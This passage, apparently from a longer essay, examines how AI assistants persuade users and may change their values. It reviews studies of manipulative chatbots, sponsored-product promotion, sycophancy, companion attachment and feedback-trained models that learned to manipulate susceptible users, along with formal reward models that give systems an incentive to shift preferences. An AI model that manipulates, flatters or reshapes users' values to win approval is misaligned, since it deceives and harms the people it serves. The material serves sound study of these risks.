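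The model used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of its responses with manipulative instructions and 8.8 per cent without them. On public policy, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting.

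Results also varied by subject and country. Both versions persuaded many people about investments, but on supplements the version without manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. So an assistant that has little effect on one subject, or in one country, may have a larger effect elsewhere.

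The tactic count is only a rough measure of the method. Ted's cigarette packet also appealed to fear, and we judged it partly by whether his fear was proportionate to the danger. The outcome measure has a bigger problem, because it treats any change towards the model's goal as a stand-in for harm. In the supplement task, one product put people to sleep quickly but risked leaving them groggy, and the other was slower and gentler. A person who switched after learning how much grogginess would bother her might have benefited. Akbulut and colleagues explain that it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, which is a good reason for the design, but it means the results show how often the model persuaded people rather than how often it hurt them.

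One shopping experiment used the buyer's own preference, backed by money, as the standard of benefit. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people browsed a real catalogue of electronic books and chose one to receive. When a chatbot could promote sponsored books in any way, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, and only 17.9 per cent noticed the persuasion. When the chatbot concealed its intent, 9.5 per cent noticed. Even people who were warned and saw "Sponsored" labels on the books chose sponsored books far more often than people whose chatbot did not actively promote them.

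The researchers then let each participant keep the book or take a dollar instead. Allcott and Kessler used the same kind of test to value energy reports, but only after households had received the reports for a winter. The participants here chose just after hearing the chatbot praise the book. It would be more informative to ask them again after they had read it, and to ask people who had chosen without a chatbot.

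### Donations and petitions

Influence can also benefit people other than the person influenced. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human. According to Tadepalli's summary, the models moved opinions on policy questions by about 5 points more than the experts did. The models were also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

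The conditions may not have suited the canvassers, who often work face to face. They had to type their messages, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start writing until the other person had replied. The experiment is still a fair test of who persuades better in a chat window, where assistants work.

The donations don't show whether the donors benefited. The donors had less money afterwards, and what they gave helped children they would never meet a little. A desire theorist would ask whether each donor wanted to help children, while an objective list theory that includes moral goodness might count the gift as good for the donor even if she gave it reluctantly. If we count everyone's welfare, the more effective persuader probably did more good. The amount raised doesn't show whether the method was legitimate either, since people also give when a fundraiser makes them ashamed to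 refuse.

The same is true of political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain, in which models urged people to sign a real petition with their name and email address or to donate to the organisation behind it. The models had sizable effects on behaviour. Since the petition was chosen at random, some people presumably signed for causes they had always supported but never acted on, as Edna had always meant to join the retirement plan. Others may have come to support the cause during the conversation. Only the second group's values changed, but the number of signatures does not distinguish the two groups.

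### Advice, companionship and well-being

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which people talked with AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships, and then reported following its advice. This is stronger evidence of influence than a change on a rating scale. It doesn't show that the advice benefited them, because people also follow bad advice, and someone who changes careers may need years to find out whether the advice was good.

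Satisfaction can also fall after advice that might have been useful. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot that informed them and shaped what they asked their doctors for. These patients were less satisfied overall, found communication with their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Yet they attended appointments, bought medicines and completed tests much as other patients did. If we go by satisfaction, the chatbot harmed them. But a patient who has learned to question a prescription may have an uncomfortable conversation and then either get a better treatment or reject one she needs. To tell whether the chatbot helped, we would have to know what happened to the patients' health.

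Companionship is harder to assess, because the assistant may increase the desire that it then satisfies. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports a trial, also from the AI Security Institute, that adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with its user. People who talked with the relationship-seeking version later scored 5.8 percentage points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. The effect was greatest when the model was only moderately relationship-seeking. The two versions did not differ significantly, on average, in whether people said goodbye to the model, which was one behavioural sign of attachment.

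A company could present the increased intention as proof that people had found something they valued. A hedonist would ask whether they also enjoyed the conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who were more distressed at being separated from the AI also intended to seek more companionship, and that the link was stronger with the relationship-seeking version. They suggest this fits a cycle in which use creates demand for further use. But people also miss their friends, so distress at separation does not prove that a relationship is bad for them.

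*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with artificial characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, which the researchers attribute to less interaction with other people. But users chose for themselves whether to seek this companionship, so people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to the characters for company. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can establish with certainty how the other 743 were doing.

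### What users approve of

Most of these studies were experiments, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to look for conversations that could disempower someone. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Values here are deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and the researchers hold that people must discover them for themselves.

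The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations the assistant confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them. In others it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages for the user to send and told them how many hours to wait. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they usually could not see what people did next. They did find users who regretted sending messages the assistant had written and said things like "it wasn't me".

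Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This is the clearest case in real use of user approval conflicting with another measure. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may reward what pleases them in the moment at the expense of their longer-term interests, or that they may have a settled wish to defer to someone else. If the second explanation is right, some of these users got what they wanted even on reflection, as a shy man might if he asked for a script, used it and made a friend.

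The approval still matters because developers use ratings of this kind to train assistants. They often train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions to train another. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. Such training could make influence self-confirming on a large scale, because whatever wins approval becomes more common whether or not it benefits anyone. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowering potential became more frequent in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in which users gave feedback.

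Assistants can win approval through sycophancy, which means favouring agreement or flattery over accuracy. According to *Tailored to you*, Cheng and colleagues found that models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and that exposure to it could reduce people's intentions to help others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure could affect how satisfied people were with their social lives. Suppose a man asks whether he owes his sister an apology and the assistant assures him that he does not. He may like the answer and rate it highly, but his sister, who does not rate it, bears most of the harm.

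### Moral judgements after two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, come closest to testing whether an assistant can change values. They asked 53 people, mostly of student age, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral the acts in various scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that covertly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

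| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Non-moral conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The shifts were still present two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Teng and colleagues describe them as growing stronger, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation. Views about how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

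The ratings could also have shifted without persuasion. When people repeat a rating that was unusually high or low, the second rating tends to be closer to the middle. Because this chatbot always argued towards the middle, such drift would look like successful persuasion. The control scenarios might not reveal it, because they started near the midpoint on average, so upward and downward drift could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this out, but an experiment that randomly assigned the direction in which the chatbot argued would be more convincing. They also infer that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, because people rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, but someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them.

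Even if the result holds, it concerns only judgements about particular acts by other people. People may become more tolerant of a manager who favours his niece without changing what they care about in their own lives. The study also has no standard of benefit, since it leaves open whether the lenient or the strict judgement was nearer the truth.

None of these studies shows that an assistant has lastingly changed what someone wants from life, or that such a change left anyone better or worse off. Two weeks, or the eight in Kalla's study, may be too short for such changes, and the year-long study of companions did not assign participants at random. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because few people had used conversational assistants for more than a few years by 2026. If an assistant gradually taught someone to prefer its company to a family she had once wanted, Sharma and colleagues'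 definition would not settle whether it had disempowered her. Her new judgements could fit her new values but not her old ones, and a single conversation from the end of the process might contain nothing to flag.

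## What rules an AI assistant's influence should follow

An assistant trained on its users' approval could gradually change what they want without anyone intending it. It can earn more approval by giving people more of what they already value, or by changing what they value until they approve of what it gives them. A training process that counts only approval rewards both equally.

Milder versions of the problem have already appeared. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation, the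 models learned to manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Neither case shows a model changing a real person's values, but in both, training for approval rewarded something other than helping users.

### A model with changing preferences

Engineers usually describe this kind of training with a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, which changes its situation, and receives a reward, a number for how good the step was. Training searches for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total reward. A single fixed function sets the rewards, so engineers can use the model without specifying whose preferences the function represents or when they held them.

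*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the user's "cognitive state" to this model, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. The same action can therefore earn different rewards under different states' reward functions, so someone has to choose which function to use.

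In the simplest example, Bob has two states, natural and influenced. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob assigns a reward of −100 to seeing conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob assigns +100. For simplicity, suppose that doing nothing earns 0 in either state.

Bob starts in the natural state, and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. He is natural Bob at the first step, but influenced Bob at the second and third steps and at the end.

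| Whose preferences score each step | Showing them three times | Doing nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at that step (real-time reward) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Influence him |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 | Influence him |

Over H steps, the real-time total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). This is positive when H is more than 2, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. With the final reward, a system that plans only one step ahead will do the same, because Bob approves of the change after it happens.

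The initial reward corresponds to trusting Ana's earlier judgement, and the final reward to trusting her later one. The real-time reward resembles Pettigrew's rule with equal weight on every self, since each self scores only what happens while it exists. It has the same weakness, because a long enough period of later devotion can outweigh any objection at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of two-state cases in which the person cannot change back. If her average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change her.

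### Why her initial preferences are not safe either

Using the initial reward gives the answer most people would want for Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will lead him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that has learned the preferences of Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie about his preferences again every few months might not help, since the chatbot may have strengthened them by then.

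A system that follows someone's initial preferences may also change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He would not pursue it on his own, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, and an assistant that still evaluates his life by his original ambition will keep encouraging him to write.

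Each of the three objectives resembles an existing training method. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles maximising final reward, because an answer may already have changed the opinions people use to rate it. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them over many conversations is using something like initial reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifications.

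Making the system plan only a short way ahead is a partial remedy. It removes any influence that takes many steps, and any that loses too much approval at first to be worthwhile. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and only later makes people distrust what they are shown, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait that a system planning further ahead might avoid.

### Eight objectives

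Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One scores the system by the preferences the person would have had without it. This lets her develop only as she would have anyway, and in Derek's case it still favours making him a poet. Another forbids the system to alter the course of her preferences, which in most of the paper's examples leaves it unable to do anything. A third counts only the next step, so it permits clickbait. A fourth treats one set of preferences as correct, such as those she would have if she were better informed, so applying it requires first settling the dispute about standards.

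The last objective, ParetoUD, is a form of the agreement rule. The system may follow a policy only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one to which no alternative would be preferred in one state without being rated lower in another. A tutor who helps a pupil toward something she would want in every state she could reach would pass. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories.

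They conclude that each objective either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their tiny examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also don't prove that a better objective is impossible. But they suspect the difficulty is deeper, because the problem remains even when they assume that the designer already knows every preference the person could have and how each action would change it.

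They also point out that changing the story can reverse our intuitions even if the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the action is a piano lesson, which a boy rates at −100 until he has learned to love music and at +100 afterwards. These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, but many people would now want the system to go ahead, so a reward function that contains only these numbers cannot distinguish educating someone from corrupting them.

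More recent proposals have not removed the difficulty. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that assistants should learn what each user prefers and keep adapting as the user changes, instead of training on an average that may fit nobody. She accepts that this could lock in people's values or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes limiting personalisation with safety constraints that apply to everyone. Personalisation would stop the majority's tastes from overriding Bob's. But an assistant that adapts to Bob still has to follow either natural Bob or influenced Bob, and the better it knows him, the more easily it could influence him.

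### Tarsney's test

Other proposals limit what an assistant may do to a user's beliefs and choices without specifying what it should maximise. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that these limits should be stricter than the ones we apply to people. We tolerate a car manufacturer that advertises one safety award and omits a rival's award from a more credible body, partly because buyers expect this and are roughly as clever as the advertiser. An AI system might do much more harm by being selective in the same way, because it can tailor what it says to millions of people at once.

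On Tarsney's account, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. The test concerns effects, so it applies whether or not the system has intentions. It also does not require a full theory of ideal reasoning. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could create, or come close to, so that they could ask people what they endorse.

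Tarsney rejects an objective standard because it would allow paternalism. A system that had to promote justified beliefs might conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly believe vaccines are generally safe. A system that had to promote people's good might exaggerate the benefits of exercise. Tarsney also expects that, in practice, the developer or the regulator would decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people.

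This works well for Bob, if he would reject the conspiracy theories after an afternoon with the evidence. It is less neutral when people dispute what counts as relevant. A researcher testing the advice Ana received would have to decide whether to show her letters from former members, and how many. The result may also depend on when the researcher asks, as with Railton's adviser.

Tarsney suggests two safeguards. Anyone publishing AI-generated content would have to disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output. Separate defensive systems would flag misleading statements and add context. Neither safeguard requires the assistant to be trustworthy, although users would have to trust the defensive system's choice of context.

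### Rules about method

A developer could also rule out certain methods whatever their results. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception and lack of transparency as harmful in themselves, on the grounds that they always circumvent rational decision-making. "Always" seems too strong, since a diner who does not know why a cafeteria puts fruit at the front can still think about what to eat. Even so, a developer can ban lying without deciding what the user should want.

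Rules for an AI assistant's influence are harder to apply if they depend on intention. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds the idea of trickery useful for describing a fraudster who uses AI as a tool, but less useful for describing a system that influences people in ways nobody planned. A rule for assistants would probably have to describe what the system does, such as inventing evidence or threatening users with its disappointment.

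Disclosure leaves the influence in place and relies on the user to resist it. In the experiments, telling people about a persuasive purpose weakened political persuasion but did not stop chatbots from selling sponsored books or a bad fund. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, worry that influence through default settings, automatic suggestions and conversation can be so ordinary that people stop noticing it. They propose better enforcement and added friction, such as making users more aware of this influence and giving them tools to interrupt it. Their position paper does not test these proposals.

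The assistant could instead present the considerations on both sides. This would have helped Ana, who heard mainly from the member. But the assistant would still have to choose which considerations to include and which to put first. It would also need some view about which questions are open, because some, such as whether Gertrude should drink from the poisoned cup, don't call for a balanced account.

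### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines a test of method with a test of harm. It bans an AI system only if all of the following hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
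3. As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to her or to others.

The European Commission's guidelines say that the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider, among other things, how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The guidelines also recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques during training, for instance by exploiting human feedback, so the ban can apply to a company even if nobody designed the technique.

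If an AI system had told Ana the lie about her job and she had flourished in the community, the ban would probably not apply, because the fourth condition would not be met. If an honest assistant had persuaded her to join and she had been miserable, the first condition would not be met. Requiring both conditions makes it less likely that a court will have to rule on what a good life is. A regulator can identify bankruptcy or a breakdown as harm on almost any theory of well-being. But a slow change in values, like the one that turned Ana against her career, might cause no harm that people with different values would all recognise.

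### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers' own rules cover much more of what assistants ordinarily do. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its mainline models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The model should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" and support "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", according to passages quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* and Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's 'Constitution' with sharper focus on ethics and safety*. Under the first phrase, the model defers to the user's judgement, but the second may require it to consider interests the user does not mention or recognise.

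In its constitution, Anthropic also tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and to treat influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can defeat their purpose in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that judgement makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate, and that firm rules make more sense where their absence would invite manipulation. Anthropic also says the model may not always live up to the document.

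OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In it, OpenAI commits to optimising for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site", which rules out treating a user's return visits as proof that she benefits. The company's summary of the rules says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". But a person's own decision may not be her best one.

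OpenAI's Model Spec has become less purely deferential over time. The first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows. When OpenAI expanded the document in 2025, it wanted models to act like a "firm sounding board" instead of giving out praise, according to The Decoder. A model that does this will sometimes change people's minds. The 2025 version also lists selective emphasis and refusing to engage with a controversial topic as ways a model might steer someone.

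In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution". They argue that appeals to constitutionalism and virtue may obscure who has the power to shape an AI system's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A company that decides how much weight to give "long-term flourishing" is choosing a standard of benefit for millions of people, and it can change that standard without asking them.

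### A restrictive marriage

Suppose Clara tells an assistant that she is happily married. Her husband controls the money and decides whom she may visit, and she gave up her job when he asked. She believes a wife should defer to her husband. She wants to be a better spouse, and in particular to stop being irritable when he refuses to let her see her sister. She mentions no violence or threats.

The assistant could simply help by advising her on patience and on how to raise disagreements calmly. It could challenge her honestly by explaining that many counsellors regard control over money and visits as a warning sign, and suggest that she talk to someone outside the marriage. Or it could frighten her into leaving by exaggerating how badly such marriages end. The entries below give inferences about what each rule would permit.

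| Rule | Help as asked | Challenge honestly | Frighten her into leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise final reward | Yes, if she ends up pleased | Yes, if she ends up more pleased | Yes, if she ends up grateful enough |
| Maximise initial reward | Yes | Probably not | No |
| ParetoUD | Not if a self who had left would object | Not if her present self objects | No |
| Tarsney's test | If she would want this help once informed | If it does not mislead her | No, because it misleads her |
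| Limits on method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both sides | Not on its own | Only with the case for her way of life | No |
| EU ban | Yes | Yes | Unless significant harm is likely |
| Anthropic's constitution | A matter of judgement | A matter of judgement | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably | If the model is not pursuing an agenda | No |

Most of the rules forbid frightening Clara into leaving, even if leaving would be good for her. They help much less in choosing between the two honest answers. A rule that limits the method of influence permits both, and the developers' rules contain phrases that support either. Tarsney's test requires us to know what Clara would want if she were informed, and she may be like Babbitt's woman, whom information could not help. On Enoch's account, her contentment would also carry less authority if injustice had produced it, but that is hard to tell from a short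 message.

The initial reward has a worse problem. Suppose Clara writes again in a year and has begun to wonder whether her husband is fair. A system that still aimed at what she first asked for would have an incentive to ease her doubt.

### Why saying nothing is also influence

The assistant cannot stay neutral by answering only the question, because advice on patience makes it easier for Clara to live without seeing her sister. If every suggestion concerns her temper, she may also conclude that her temper is the problem. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that people tend to experience a chatbot's output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding, even when they know better. If the assistant doesn't mention the restrictions, Clara may therefore take that as a sign that a sensible adviser sees nothing odd in them.

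Refusing to discuss Clara's marriage would not be neutral either. She might take the refusal as condemnation, or ask her husband the same question. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and admit that "nothing" can be hard to define. For Clara, it could mean a refusal, or a world without assistants in which she calls her sister. Her response to the same advice could count as a benefit against one baseline and a harm against the other.

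### Restraint or challenge

Suppose 1,000 women send Clara's message. For 900 of them, the arrangement suits a life they have thought about and chosen. The other 100 have learned to be content because they are afraid of their husbands. The assistant cannot tell the two groups apart.

If the assistant challenges them all, a company's software will tell 900 women who asked for modest help that their husbands may be abusive. Some will stop confiding in it, and some may lose confidence in marriages that were good for them. Each of them knows her husband, her faith and her alternatives far better than an assistant that has read one paragraph. The challenge could also be dangerous for the other 100 if a husband who decides whom his wife may visit also reads her messages. And an assistant that raises the same doubts with everyone spreads one view of marriage across many cultures. Clara has the right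 to decide how to live, and she has not asked anyone to reconsider that decision for her.

If the assistant simply helps them all, it teaches 100 frightened women to adapt to the men who frighten them. Some have no one else to talk to because their husbands have isolated them, so this may be the only chance for anybody outside the marriage to mention that other people would find their situation alarming. A woman in the larger group can dismiss an unwelcome remark in a few seconds, but a woman in the smaller group may lose years if the assistant says nothing. Deferring to her contentment also means deferring to the man who produced it and helping him maintain it. Treating Clara as an adult includes trusting her to hear something true that she did not ask for, and she can still decide to stay.

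The assistant could give the advice and add a question, such as what happens when she tells her husband that she is going to see her sister anyway. The question would itself influence her by suggesting that she could go, but she could easily ignore it, and her answer could supply facts that both arguments depend on. If she answers that he would lock her out, the case for restraint becomes much weaker, except for the need to avoid putting her in danger. If she says that they would have a row and she would go, there is much less reason to challenge her. She may answer that she has never told him no, in which case neither she nor the assistant knows what he would do.
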